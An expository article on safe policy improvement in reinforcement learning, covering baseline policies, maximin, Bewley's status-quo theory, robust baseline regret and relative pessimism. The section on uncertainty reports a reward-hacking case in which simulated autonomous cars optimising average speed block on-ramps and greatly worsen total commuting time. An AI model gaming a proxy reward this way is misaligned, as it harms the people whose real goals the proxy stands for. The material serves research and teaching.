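# Safe policy improvement: using a baseline policy to limit caution and risk

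## Baselines, uncertain goals and why worst-case choice can stall

Safe policy improvement means replacing an existing way of making decisions only when the new one will do no worse, either certainly or with a stated high probability. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, but it arises whenever someone proposes changing a working procedure. For example, an analyst might offer a hospital a new dosing protocol, or an investor a new trading rule, that looks better on last year's records. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out that a manager will usually refuse to deploy such a replacement without some assurance about how it compares with what is already in use.

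The baseline is the policy already in use, and it sets the standard for a new policy to beat. People have also seen more of its consequences than those of any other policy, so if a learner stays close to it, the data, and perhaps the stated goal, should still be somewhat reliable.

### Policies, returns and rewards

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a number (the reward) for each state and action. For a commuter driving to work, the state is the car's location and how heavy the traffic is, the actions are the possible turns, and the probabilities include the chance that a turn leads into a jam.

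A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might be "take the motorway before seven and toss a coin after seven". Its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns. Discounting multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, so next month's quick journey counts for less than today's.

The occupancy measure, written μ, is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, multiply the return by 1 − γ, which turns the sum into an average, and then write it as

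J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

where π is the policy, R the reward function, and the sum runs over all states *s* and actions *a*. If the commuter spends 70 percent of her time on stretches worth 3 and 30 percent on stretches worth 1, her return is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. This may look like bookkeeping, but it has a useful consequence. Two policies that divide their time in nearly the same way earn nearly the same return under any reward of moderate size, including rewards that nobody has written down. Much of the case for staying near a baseline when the goal is unclear rests on that.

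The baseline policy is the existing or trusted policy against which people judge a new one; for the commuter, it is the route she has driven for years. (Papers also call it the base, reference, behaviour or safe policy.)

The true reward expresses what people really want, and the learner usually has no access to it. The learner instead optimizes a proxy reward, which is a measurable or learned substitute. For example, the commuter wants to arrive on time and unhurt, but her dashboard shows only average speed. Average speed is a decent proxy on an ordinary morning, but it fails badly if a driver tries only to maximize it, because she could do that by circling the ring road and never arriving.

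Something close to this happens in a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues use, where a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The proxy is average speed, the true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the baseline imitates ordinary human driving. When the researchers trained a policy on speed alone, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving quickly but left the cars on the ramps stuck. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the baseline to a median of about −57,400. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking, which they define as optimizing a proxy until the true reward falls below that of the baseline policy.

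### Uncertainty about the world, the data and the goal

An uncertainty set contains the models or reward functions that a planner treats as possible. The commuter's might contain every traffic pattern within ten minutes of the forecast. The set's contents, and whether experience can shrink it, depend on what she is uncertain about.

She may not know how the world responds. Petrik and colleagues assume that the reward is known but the transition probabilities are not. They estimate those probabilities from past data and, for each state and action, set a bound on the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and real probabilities. If the estimate for a turning is 80 percent clear road and 20 percent jam, and the bound is 0.2, the real chance of clear road is between 70 and 90 percent. The uncertainty set contains every set of transition probabilities within the bounds.

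She may also not know how well a policy performs, because her data are finite. Ten trips on a new route, averaging four minutes faster, are weak evidence if three of them fell in the school holidays. Even someone who simply averages past journeys, without modelling the roads, faces this doubt. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) study the hard version in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, where the learner has a fixed dataset and can't test new policies. They mention crop management and clinical tests, where a treatment's outcome may take years to show and a bad update can do damage in the meantime. In practice, doubt about the world and doubt about performance overlap heavily, and more journeys reduce both.

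Collecting more journeys does much less to reduce uncertainty about what the reward should be. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that a learner can observe transitions but, except in simple settings, can't observe a reward function. Somebody has to supply it, and people find it very hard to turn their preferences into exact numbers. Petrik and colleagues remark that their method extends easily to estimated rewards, and Laroche and colleagues allow for errors in them, but those are errors in measuring a reward that the dataset records. If the dataset records average speed, a million journeys give an extremely precise estimate of it, but that doesn't establish that average speed is the right thing to reward.

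Watching what people do doesn't settle what they want either. A theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that for every policy and every reward function, some planner (a way of turning goals into actions) would produce exactly that policy from that reward. A man driving laps of a ring road may love driving, or he may hate it and be very bad at choosing routes. The paper adds that whichever compatible reward a machine maximizes, nobody can rule out a shortfall at least half as large as the worst one possible. The result is severe because it places no restriction on the planner. Practical methods avoid this problem by assuming something about the person, for instance that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, so their conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption.

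*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and tests it on both. The robot then meets lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in testing, so the weight in the written reward carries no information about what the engineer wants the robot to do there. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the engineer meant in the test environment, keeping all the rewards that fit that evidence, and planning cautiously over them.

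### Maximin and the option of doing nothing

The most cautious way to plan over an uncertainty set is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome over the set is best. When the rewards are uncertain, the planner looks for the policy π that maximizes the minimum of J(π, R) over all R in the set.

The classic complaint against maximin comes from Harsanyi (1975), who argues against John Rawls's account of justice in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome in New York is a poor job, while the worst in Chicago is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires taking the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job, and the same reasoning would forbid ever crossing a street.

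Worst-case choice can also make robots too cautious. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, mention a car that never merges onto a busy highway and a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their own planner, which avoids lava, would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

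A maximin planner tends to favor doing nothing because the value of doing nothing often varies little across hypotheses, so its worst case is mild. Suppose a machine has four options and its owners can't rule out any of three reward functions, R1, R2 and R3. The machine's present work is worth doing under R1 and R2 but does harm under R3.

| Option | R1 | R2 | R3 | Worst value | Worst gain over the baseline |
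|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | −5 |
| Baseline | 5 | 4 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Action A | 7 | 5 | −5 | −5 | **1** |
| Action C | 12 | −3 | −20 | −20 | −14 |

An owner who follows maximin switches the machine off, since 0 beats −5, −6 and −20. Now compare each option with the baseline column by column. Action A gains 2, 1 and 1, so whichever reward is the true one, it beats the baseline by at least 1, and no other option guarantees any gain at all. (Action C is what an optimizer would pick if somebody handed it R1 as a proxy. If the true reward were R2 or R3, that would be reward hacking.)

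The same table shows the drawback of choosing A. If R3 is the true reward, A yields −5, while switching off yields 0. A improves on a harmful baseline, but a guaranteed gain of 1 doesn't remove the harm the baseline was already doing. This is a good reply for a defender of maximin to make, and the best one available.

How much weight it deserves depends on facts outside the table. If the machine will run on its baseline anyway, moving to A cuts the harm under R3 from 6 to 5 and does no worse under the other rewards. If the owners are free to switch it off, the choice depends on how probable R3 is, because switching off has a higher expected value than A only when R3's probability is above one half. The zeros for switching off are also an assumption, and they would be wrong for an insulin pump, because switching one off can harm the patient.

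Maximin's choice depends on the switched-off row being zero in every column. Adding 20 to every entry under R3 doesn't change the gaps between the options, so nobody who believed in R3 would choose differently. But the worst values become 0 for switching off, 4 for the baseline, 5 for A and −3 for C, so the maximin planner now picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem with their robot and concluded that "Rewards need a reference point". Of the several they tried, one gave the robot's starting position the value 0 under every reward, which makes the robot stay put when the reward estimates vary a lot (they count this in its favour). Another used average behaviour in the test environment and did best in their comparison, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation. In the original table, the reference point is the switched-off machine. The comparison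 with the baseline differs from maximin in setting the baseline's row to zero instead.

References other than a baseline can also get the machine to act. Regan and Boutilier compare each policy with the best available one under the same reward, and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the table, that is again A, which never falls more than 5 short of the best option. A baseline has the advantage of being familiar, because people have watched it run, whereas the best policy for some hypothetical reward may be one that nobody has tried.

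*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds the reference point into the uncertainty set. The set contains every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy over the states and actions a reference policy visits, with all rewards required to have the same average under that policy. The reference policy then earns the same return whichever reward is true, so maximin over the set also maximizes the worst-case gain over this baseline. But the correlation doesn't limit the reward for states and actions that the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. A strict maximin planner would therefore avoid the off switch if the reference policy never uses it.

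Comparing an agent with a baseline can also make it more cautious. Brown and colleagues tested an agent on a small grid of red and white cells with unknown rewards, giving it a single demonstration that stayed on white cells. They sampled 2,000 reward functions in proportion to how well each explained the demonstration, and had the agent maximize its average result over the worst 5 percent. When the result was plain return, the agent took a shortcut through a red cell, since white cells might also carry penalties and the longer route crosses more of them. When the result was return minus the demonstrator's return, the agent avoided red cells altogether, because if red carries a large penalty, crossing a red cell would make its return much lower than the demonstrator's.

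Harsanyi's deeper objection also applies here, because the worst gain over a baseline is still a worst case. He thinks it irrational to let behaviour depend wholly on an unlikely misfortune, however little probability one gives it. He grants that maximin is sometimes reasonable, but only where it does about as well as maximizing expected utility. One far-fetched reward under which A does slightly worse than the baseline is enough to make a strict planner keep the baseline, much as economists' assumption of inertia keeps the status quo unless every admitted probability favours the change. With the New York job as baseline, such a planner still turns down Chicago. The baseline only changes what the planner falls back on when the hypotheses conflict, and a working policy is often a better fallback than doing nothing.

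Brown and colleagues soften maximin by maximizing a weighted mix of the average result and the average over the worst few percent of results. This at least partly answers Harsanyi's objection, but it requires a probability distribution over reward functions, which people who use maximin usually say they don't have.

### The general form of the guarantee

With finite data nobody can promise that a new policy is at least as good as the baseline in every conceivable world. The usual guarantee therefore allows a little slack, ζ (zeta), and a small probability of failure, δ (delta):

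P( J(new policy) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

If the baseline earns 100, ζ is 2 and δ is 0.05, then the new policy earns at least 98 with a probability of at least 95 percent. Laroche and colleagues use this form, as does *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019). Petrik and colleagues instead use ζ for a guaranteed gain. Their new policy must beat the baseline by at least ζ in every model in the uncertainty set. Comparing both policies on the same model each time is the idea behind what they call robust baseline regret. In their sense, action A has a ζ of 1.

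The probability in the formula covers uncertainty about the environment but not chance variation between runs. J is an average over runs, so a policy that satisfies the inequality by a wide margin can still do very badly on a single run.

With more data, a designer can shrink both ζ and δ. But J is always the return under a particular reward, which is normally the proxy. A policy certified not to lower average speed could still block an on-ramp. So the question is whether a baseline can help with an uncertain goal as it does with scarce data, by leaving the learner free enough to act and improve while limiting how far it can exploit a flawed proxy.

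## Keeping the status quo unless every hypothesis favours a change

Maximin can stall because it judges each option by its worst outcome. Economists have worked out a rule that instead judges changes from the status quo. A person keeps what she has unless an alternative is better under every hypothesis she takes seriously. Bewley sets out the theory in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), first circulated as a Yale discussion paper in 1986.

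The name refers to Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. In orthodox decision theory this distinction doesn't affect behaviour, because a rational person assigns a single subjective probability to every event and uses these probabilities to maximize expected utility. Bewley finds it odd that this theory implies people should be willing to bet on many everyday disagreements, since they rarely do so outside casinos and race tracks. For example, if two business partners have the same aims and information but disagree about whether to open a second shop, the theory implies that they usually hold different probabilities, and so should be willing to bet against each other on how the shop would do.

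Bewley also wanted to explain why wages are rigid and contracts are long. He says that "exasperation and defeat" with the usual tools (risk aversion and private information) led him to the theory.

### Dropping completeness

Completeness is the axiom that a person can rank any two options, as better, worse or equally good. Bewley drops it and keeps the other standard axioms. More utility is better than less. Preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. They also satisfy independence, which means that mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change their ranking. Together with a technical condition on continuity and one on how preferences respond to information, these axioms imply that there is a set Π of probability distributions over the states of the world such that

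x ≻ y if and only if E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π

Here x and y list a utility payoff for each state, x ≻ y means that the person prefers x to y, and E_π[x] is the expected payoff of x under π. If Π contains one distribution, this rule, called the unanimity rule, is ordinary expected utility. The larger Π is, the more pairs of options the person can't rank.

The proof starts from independence, which makes the ranking of x and y depend only on the difference x − y. The differences that are improvements form a convex cone, because adding two improvements or scaling one up gives another improvement. A standard theorem then shows that the cone consists of all differences whose weighted sum is positive under every weighting in some set. The weights are positive because more utility is always better, so they can be scaled to sum to one and treated as probabilities.

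Because only differences matter, adding the same amount to both options in one state never changes their ranking, as it can under maximin.

### A bet refused from both sides

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a new railway line opens by June. An investor can say only that the line will open in time with a probability *p* between 0.3 and 0.6, and the stakes are small enough to treat money as utility. A dealer offers to buy or sell the ticket at 45 cents.

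Buying changes her expected wealth by *p* − 0.45 and selling changes it by 0.45 − *p*, so either trade could have an expected result anywhere from a loss of 15 cents to a gain of 15 cents. She refuses both because neither is better than doing nothing under every probability in her range. She would buy only at a price below 30 cents and sell only at a price above 60. An orthodox investor would buy or sell unless her probability were exactly 0.45.

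She isn't indifferent, because if she were, a one-cent discount would persuade her to buy, and it doesn't. But the unanimity rule alone doesn't explain why she refuses, because it leaves buying, selling and doing nothing unranked and so permits any of them. Bewley therefore adds inertia, the assumption that a person leaves the status quo only for an alternative she prefers to it.

Inertia also explains why the partners don't bet. If a second investor puts *p* between 0.5 and 0.8, no price suits both investors. If the second's range were 0.65 to 0.8, they would trade at 62 cents, because the second's lowest probability would exceed the first's highest.

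So far maximin gives the same answer, because each trade has a worst expected result of −15 cents and doing nothing has 0. The two rules differ when the investor already has something at stake. Suppose she owns a bus company that will lose $1 if the line opens, so the ticket insures her. Her worst expected loss is 60 cents without the ticket, and buying it replaces that with a certain loss of 45 cents. Under maximin she buys, and would pay up to 60 cents. Under Bewley's rule, buying still changes her expected result by *p* − 0.45, so she refuses the ticket at any price above 30 cents, its lowest expected payout.

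Bewley uses this difference to explain why so many insurance markets are missing. An experiment by Roca and colleagues gives some support to Bewley's account of how people behave. Ortoleva (2008) reports in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* that they gave people a bet, offered to exchange it for another, and found that people tended to keep a bet with unknown odds even when the alternative had known odds. Aversion to unknown odds would have led them to swap. But many people think maximin is a better guide to what the uninsured bus owner should do.

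### Why inertia might be rational

Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it. He defines a rational person as someone who does the best she can, with reason and the available information, to further her own interests and values. If those don't rank two options, neither choice goes against them, so she can keep the status quo when it is one of the two.

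Bewley still has to define the status quo, which is difficult because someone who planned her whole life in advance, with every contingency covered, would never meet a new option. His clearest answer is that new options are surprises to which she had given probability zero, and that the status quo is the plan she was following when they appeared.

Bewley also considers new options that the decision maker foresees but can separate from the rest of her affairs. A plan is undominated if no other plan is better under every probability in her set. He proves that if the new options are independent of everything else, some undominated plan takes them up only when they are an improvement. Without independence, there may be no such plan.

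Most people don't plan like that, so he ends with a looser version in which they make rough plans and keep to them until they see something better. He admits that this can lead to mistakes. In his example, someone borrows against an uncertain income and ignores a slight chance that insurance will be offered later. However slight that chance is, she would do better under every probability in her set by borrowing a little more now and buying some insurance if it is offered. The looser version describes only what a sensible person with limited imagination might do.

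The standard argument against incomplete preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave a person poorer. Suppose our investor owned the railway ticket and had no inertia. She might sell it for 45 cents, since she can't rank the ticket against that sum, and then buy it back for 46 for the same reason. She is now a cent poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. With inertia she refuses both, because she accepts a swap only if it raises her expected wealth under every probability in Π. No series of such swaps can bring her back to where she started with the same money or less.

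This argument applies to trades that come as surprises and that she actually makes. If she foresaw the series of trades, some of her successive choices might be intransitive, but she would still be protected because her overall plan is undominated. Bewley adds that merely hypothetical choices "could be highly intransitive".

Bewley also grants that critics may see the indeterminacy of choice as a defect of the theory, since theories should explain as much as possible. Two people with the same preferences can choose differently, and neither will want to switch to the other's choice. An observer who knows their preferences can tell which options are undominated and better than the status quo, but not which of those they will take. Bewley suspects that this indeterminacy is real and that a better theory would also have to accommodate it.

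### Later theories of the status quo

Bewley assumes incomplete preferences and adds inertia. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) starts from observed choices and builds a theory that allows for status quo bias and keeps the standard theory as a special case. In Ortoleva's account of the result, a person leaves the status quo only for an option that is better on all of several utility scales. The unanimity requirement can therefore apply to criteria as well as probabilities, so someone might change jobs only if the new one has better pay, a shorter commute and nicer colleagues.

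Masatlioglu and Ok's later paper, *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), divides the decision into two steps. The status quo rules out some of the options, and the person then maximizes an ordinary utility function over those that remain. Masatlioglu and Ok also assume that a very bad status quo has no influence on the choice. For example, someone who has job offers in Boston and San Diego and would otherwise be homeless picks the better job. They admit that this example favours the assumption, because if her default were a job in New York that she was sure to leave, it might still tilt her towards Boston.

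Ortoleva connects this approach to Bewley's. He assumes that making an option the status quo can only strengthen its position, adds conditions such as monotonicity and a form of independence, and derives a set of probabilities from them. The person then behaves as Bewley describes, leaving the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability in the set. Ortoleva also specifies how to choose among several options that pass this test, which Bewley left open. In one version, the person ranks them by maximin over a smaller set of probabilities. Having a status quo therefore makes her act as though she were more uncertain.

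Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, show how close the unanimity rule is to maximin. They model a person as having two rankings of the options. The first contains only the preferences she could convince others are right, and it follows the unanimity rule (with "at least as good" in place of "better"). The second contains the preferences that nobody can convince her are wrong, and it is complete because she eventually has to decide. Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires every preference in the first ranking to hold in the second. Caution requires that if she can't justify an uncertain option over a certain one, the second ranking places the certain one at least as high.

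The railway ticket's expected value is between 30 and 60 cents, so she can justify taking it over any certain sum up to 30 cents. She can't justify taking it over a larger sum, so under Caution she takes the cash. The ticket is therefore worth exactly its worst expected value to her, 30 cents. This makes maximin the unanimity rule with a certain outcome as the fallback, whereas Bewley's rule falls back on the status quo. Gilboa and colleagues concede that Caution is extreme. They also remark that what counts as hard evidence is partly subjective, like a significance level in statistics, so even the set of probabilities depends partly on a choice.

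None of this explains how evidence should eventually lead someone to abandon the status quo. In *Rational Status Quo*, Gilboa and Wang (2018) ask when an observer can explain someone's decision to keep the status quo as a sensible response to data. In their model, a person has one theory under which her current choice is best, and several rival theories. She keeps that choice as long as her theory makes the data at least as likely as each rival does.

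Suppose an employee's theory is that each week at work has a 10 percent chance of being bad. A rival theory puts the chance at 30 percent, and if it is right, she should leave. If one of ten weeks is bad, the likelihoods are about 0.039 under her theory and 0.012 under the rival, so she stays. If three of the ten are bad, they are about 0.0005 and 0.0022, so she leaves. A more general version of the rule lets her require stronger evidence before leaving.

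In Bewley's theory, one hypothesis that doesn't favour a change is enough to keep the status quo, whereas in Gilboa and Wang's, one sufficiently successful rival is enough to end it. Their account also implies that if a piece of news makes someone abandon the status quo, more news of exactly the same kind can't bring her back to it. They propose this as a test but don't run it.

### Is the status quo worth deferring to?

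One objection is that the status quo is arbitrary. Bewley replies that it is what the person already planned to do, and Bossert and Suzumura (2007) similarly suggest the option chosen at the previous stage, if it is still available. That is a reasonable answer when something is clearly already under way. It helps less when a lease is expiring, because staying in the flat and letting the lease lapse could each count as the status quo.

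The existing plan may also have been an arbitrary choice. Chambers and Melkonyan (2018), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, describe farmers with the same land and the same incomplete preferences, one of whom invests in irrigation while another doesn't. Neither plan has to be better than the other under every probability, but each farmer will then treat their own plan as the status quo and keep it.

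Choices also depend on the order in which options appear. Suppose two jobs are each better than someone's present one under every hypothesis, but she can't rank them against each other. If the offers come unexpectedly, one after the other, she takes the first and keeps it. A defender of the rule can answer that she has no reason for regret, because she doesn't consider the other job better.

That answer doesn't cover every case. Suppose our investor, holding nothing, gets a surprise offer to buy the railway ticket at 40 cents and later another to sell one at 50. She refuses both, because both prices lie between 30 and 60. Had the offers come together, she would have accepted the pair and made 10 cents for certain. So keeping to the status quo can make her miss a sure gain, even though it protects her from a sure loss. Chambers and Melkonyan cite a proof by Mandler that, in "simple" choice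 environments, keeping to the status quo never leads through a series of choices to a dominated outcome. The investor's case shows why the proof needs that restriction.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord raise a different worry with their reversal test. People who object both to raising some quantity and to lowering it need to explain why its present level should be the best one. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their objections. There is plenty of evidence for this bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's (1988) *Status quo bias in decision making* found in experiments that people stick disproportionately with the status quo, and found the same pattern in data on university staff's health and retirement plans. Masatlioglu and Ok describe an experiment by Knetsch in which almost half of the participants picked the first of two goods when they chose freely, but around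 90 percent kept it when they had been given it at the start. Choosing between two ordinary goods involves little Knightian uncertainty, so Bewley's theory probably doesn't explain much of this difference.

An investor who refuses both to buy and to sell at 45 cents seems open to the reversal test. She can reply that she can't tell whether either trade would make her worse off, so she isn't claiming that her present holding is the best one.

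But suppose someone gives her the ticket overnight. She wouldn't pay 45 cents for it yesterday and won't sell it for 45 cents today, though her beliefs about the railway haven't changed. Any reason to favour whatever is in place would have to come from something other than those beliefs. Switching may take money or effort, or the existing arrangement may have a longer record. The default may also be informative, as Gilboa and Wang suggest is the case when a pension form's default is what most employees in similar positions chose. Reasons like these can go into the payoffs and probabilities, where people can check them. Without them, inertia is a workable way to settle choices that nothing else settles, but it gives no grounds for thinking the status quo is good.

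## Comparing the new policy with the baseline in every possible model

Bewley's rule permits a change that is better under every hypothesis, but it doesn't choose between several such changes, and it gives no method for finding one among the vast number of policies that even a small decision process allows. Petrik and colleagues turn their same-model comparison into an optimization problem, which does both. They look for the policy whose smallest gain over the baseline is largest:

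max_π min_ξ [ J(π, ξ) − J(π_B, ξ) ]

Here π_B is the baseline and ξ (xi) is one possible set of transition probabilities. Regret is the same difference with its sign reversed, so solving this problem minimizes robust baseline regret.

The solution is safe. The baseline's gain over itself is 0 in every model, so the best policy's smallest gain is at least 0. The true model is one of those considered, so the best policy's gain in the true model is also at least 0.

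The second line fails if the true model lies outside the set, so the set has to be wide. Petrik and colleagues give a formula for how wide it must be for a given amount of data. With 36 states, 4 actions and 95 percent confidence, 100 observations of each state-action pair bound the total error in the transition probabilities at about 0.81, where the largest possible error is 2. Lowering the bound to 0.2 takes about 1,650 observations of each pair. When sets are this wide, how the planner uses them matters a lot.

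### The standard test and where it goes wrong

The usual method starts from a robust Markov decision process. The planner imagines an opponent who picks the worst transition probabilities within the bounds, and finds the policy that earns the most against this opponent, which is maximin over models. She then adopts that policy only if its worst return is higher than the baseline's best return:

min_ξ J(π, ξ) > max_ξ J(π_B, ξ)

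If the new policy fails the test, she keeps the baseline. This test is also safe, but it can evaluate the two policies under different models, like comparing a new route on a snowy morning with the old route on a clear one. As a result, the baseline fails the test against itself if its return is at all uncertain.

Petrik and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states. In the first, the planner knows the dynamics exactly, and the baseline takes an action slightly worse than the best one. In the second, the outcome could be very good or very bad, but the baseline already takes the best action.

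| Policy | Return if the second state turns out well | Return if it turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Gain | 1 | 1 |

The standard test rejects the optimal policy because its worst return, −9, is below the baseline's best, 10. The relative comparison accepts it because it returns 1 more than the baseline in both models. Maximin also selects the optimal policy, since −9 is better than the baseline's worst return of −10, so the planner loses the improvement only at the final test.

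She could lose a much bigger gain. If the uncertain state is worth plus or minus S to both policies, the test rejects any gain smaller than 2S, so a large enough S will make it reject a gain of any size.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

A planner who wants a guaranteed gain over a baseline may need a randomized policy, even though some deterministic policy is always optimal when she knows the model. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, the baseline returns 2 in the first model and 1 in the second. One alternative returns 3 and 1, and another returns 2 and 2. Each alternative gains 1 in one model and nothing in the other, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them with a fair coin gains 1/2 on average in both models.

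The best deterministic guarantee in this example is 0, so no constant factor limits how much a planner can lose by ruling out randomization. But the 1/2 guaranteed by randomizing is an average, and the planner may gain nothing on a single run. An online shop can accept that, but a hospital might find it harder to explain to a patient.

### How far from the best possible policy

Being no worse than the baseline is a modest aim, so Petrik and colleagues also bound how far their solution can fall short of the truly optimal policy. The shortfall is at most the smaller of two quantities. One is the baseline's own shortfall. The other is

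2γR_max / (1 − γ)² × (ē* + ē_B)

where R_max is the largest possible reward, and ē* and ē_B are the average model errors in the states that the optimal policy and the baseline visit. Errors in places that neither policy goes to don't count. If a planner simply trusts her estimated model, the corresponding bound depends on the largest error anywhere, and nothing guarantees that the result is safe.

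The formula gives a loose bound. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front is 180, while returns can't differ by more than 20. Average errors of 0.06 along each path are enough to make the bound uninformative, leaving only the guarantee that the new policy does no worse than the baseline. If the errors are equal everywhere, the formula is also twice as large as the bound for trusting the model, which the paper calls weaker. The standard test has the same bound as the relative method, so the case for the relative method rests on experiments and examples like the one with −9 and 10.

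### A hard problem and a shortcut

The imagined opponent can easily find the worst case for a single policy. The bounds for each state and action are separate, so the opponent can pick the worst transitions one state at a time, working backwards. In the relative problem, the opponent needs transitions that lower the new policy's return and raise the baseline's, but where both policies take the same action, transitions that lower one policy's return may also lower the other's.

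Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their proof takes the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and translates it into a pair of decision processes. The opponent's transitions represent the assignment, and the gap between the two returns reaches its extreme only if the formula can be satisfied.

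The problem becomes easy if the planner knows exactly what the baseline's actions lead to. The baseline's return is then the same in every model, so subtracting it doesn't affect the choice, and the problem reduces to ordinary maximin, which is solvable in polynomial time. Maximin can't do worse than the baseline here, because the baseline is itself an option with a certain return.

The approximate algorithm sets the error bound to zero for every action the baseline would take, even where the model may be wrong. It keeps the other bounds and solves the resulting easier problem. Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for thinking this is harmless: the data often come from running the baseline, so its actions are the best understood, and errors in shared transitions tend to affect both policies alike.

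Both reasons can fail together. Suppose a commuter's baseline policy takes a mountain road only when the motorway is closed, about one morning in a hundred. A new policy takes the road every day and drives it as the baseline would. The commuter has little data about the road, but the algorithm treats it as fully known. The true model may then lie outside the reduced set, so the two-line safety proof no longer applies.

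### The grid and the battery

The first experiment models customers of a website as a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows. The columns represent stages of the interaction and determine the reward, and the rows represent things like overall satisfaction. Attempts to move along the columns fail with a probability of 0.9 in one row and 0.2 or 0.3 in the others. The baseline is the policy that would be best if rows didn't matter. Petrik and colleagues estimated models from varying numbers of samples and compared four methods over 40 runs: trusting the model, the standard robust test, their approximate algorithm, and a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model's estimates are uncertain.

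With few samples, the approximate algorithm did much better than the other three. It kept to the baseline where the model was poor and changed only the actions it had good data on. Trusting the model could give a policy significantly worse than the baseline. The penalty method was extremely cautious, which isn't surprising, since with γ = 0.9 the penalty for an error bound of 0.1 is nine tenths of the maximum reward. The samples came from a policy that acted at random, so the baseline's actions were no better understood than any others, and the algorithm's success here can't depend on the first of the two reasons for using it.

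The second experiment involves buying and selling electricity with a battery that wears out. The battery's physics is well understood, and the only uncertainty is how the price moves between ten levels. The baseline is the best policy for a cruder version with three price levels. Low prices occur more often than high ones, so the model is more reliable for some prices than for others, which is the situation the method is meant for. The approximate algorithm did best in most cases, though over only five runs. Trading doesn't affect the price in this model, so errors in predicting the price affect both policies, which makes this about as favourable a test as the algorithm could have.

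The reward is known in both experiments, as it is in the theory. The known-baseline shortcut depends on this, because with an uncertain reward the baseline's return would vary even if its dynamics were known exactly.

### Relative and absolute pessimism

Real problems often have too many states for anyone to write down a set of models. Offline reinforcement learning, which works from a fixed dataset, usually handles this with pessimism, assigning low values where the data leave room for doubt. For example, the method in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) looks for a policy that maximizes a lower bound on its value. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this absolute pessimism in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They instead propose relative pessimism, which maximizes a lower bound on the policy's gain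 over the behaviour policy that produced the data.

Their algorithm trains two neural networks against each other. The actor is the new policy, π. The critic is a function f(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the actor afterwards. Training picks the critic that minimizes

average of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ] + β × inconsistency

The average is over the recorded states and actions, and f(s, π) is the critic's estimate for the actor's choice in the same state. The inconsistency measures how poorly the critic's estimates fit the recorded rewards and transitions, and β sets its weight. The actor then maximizes the first term.

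This is safe because the first term is a lower bound on the actor's true gain, scaled by 1 − γ, and the actor maximizes that bound. If the critic were exactly right, its inconsistency would be 0 and its first term would equal the scaled gain. The critic that training picks has a total no higher than that, and since inconsistency is never negative, its first term can't exceed the scaled gain. For the behaviour policy, the bound is exactly 0 whatever the critic, because the two estimates cancel on average. The best actor's bound is therefore at least 0, and so is its true gain.

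This argument does not depend on β. If β is 0, the learner ignores the rewards and imitates the behaviour policy. Under absolute pessimism, a critic with β at 0 can give every policy the lowest possible value, so the actor has nothing to learn from. Independence from β matters in practice because β is hard to choose from a fixed dataset. On a simulated hopping robot, Cheng and colleagues found that their method beat the behaviour policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, whereas absolute pessimism did so only for a narrow range.

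The argument assumes that the critic's class of functions contains the true values and that the actor can represent the behaviour policy. A finite dataset can also cause a shortfall, which shrinks as the data grow, provided β grows more slowly than the number of samples. The following scores are medians over ten runs on a standard benchmark, with β chosen separately for each method by testing policies in the simulator.

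| Task and data | Behaviour policy | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert data | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
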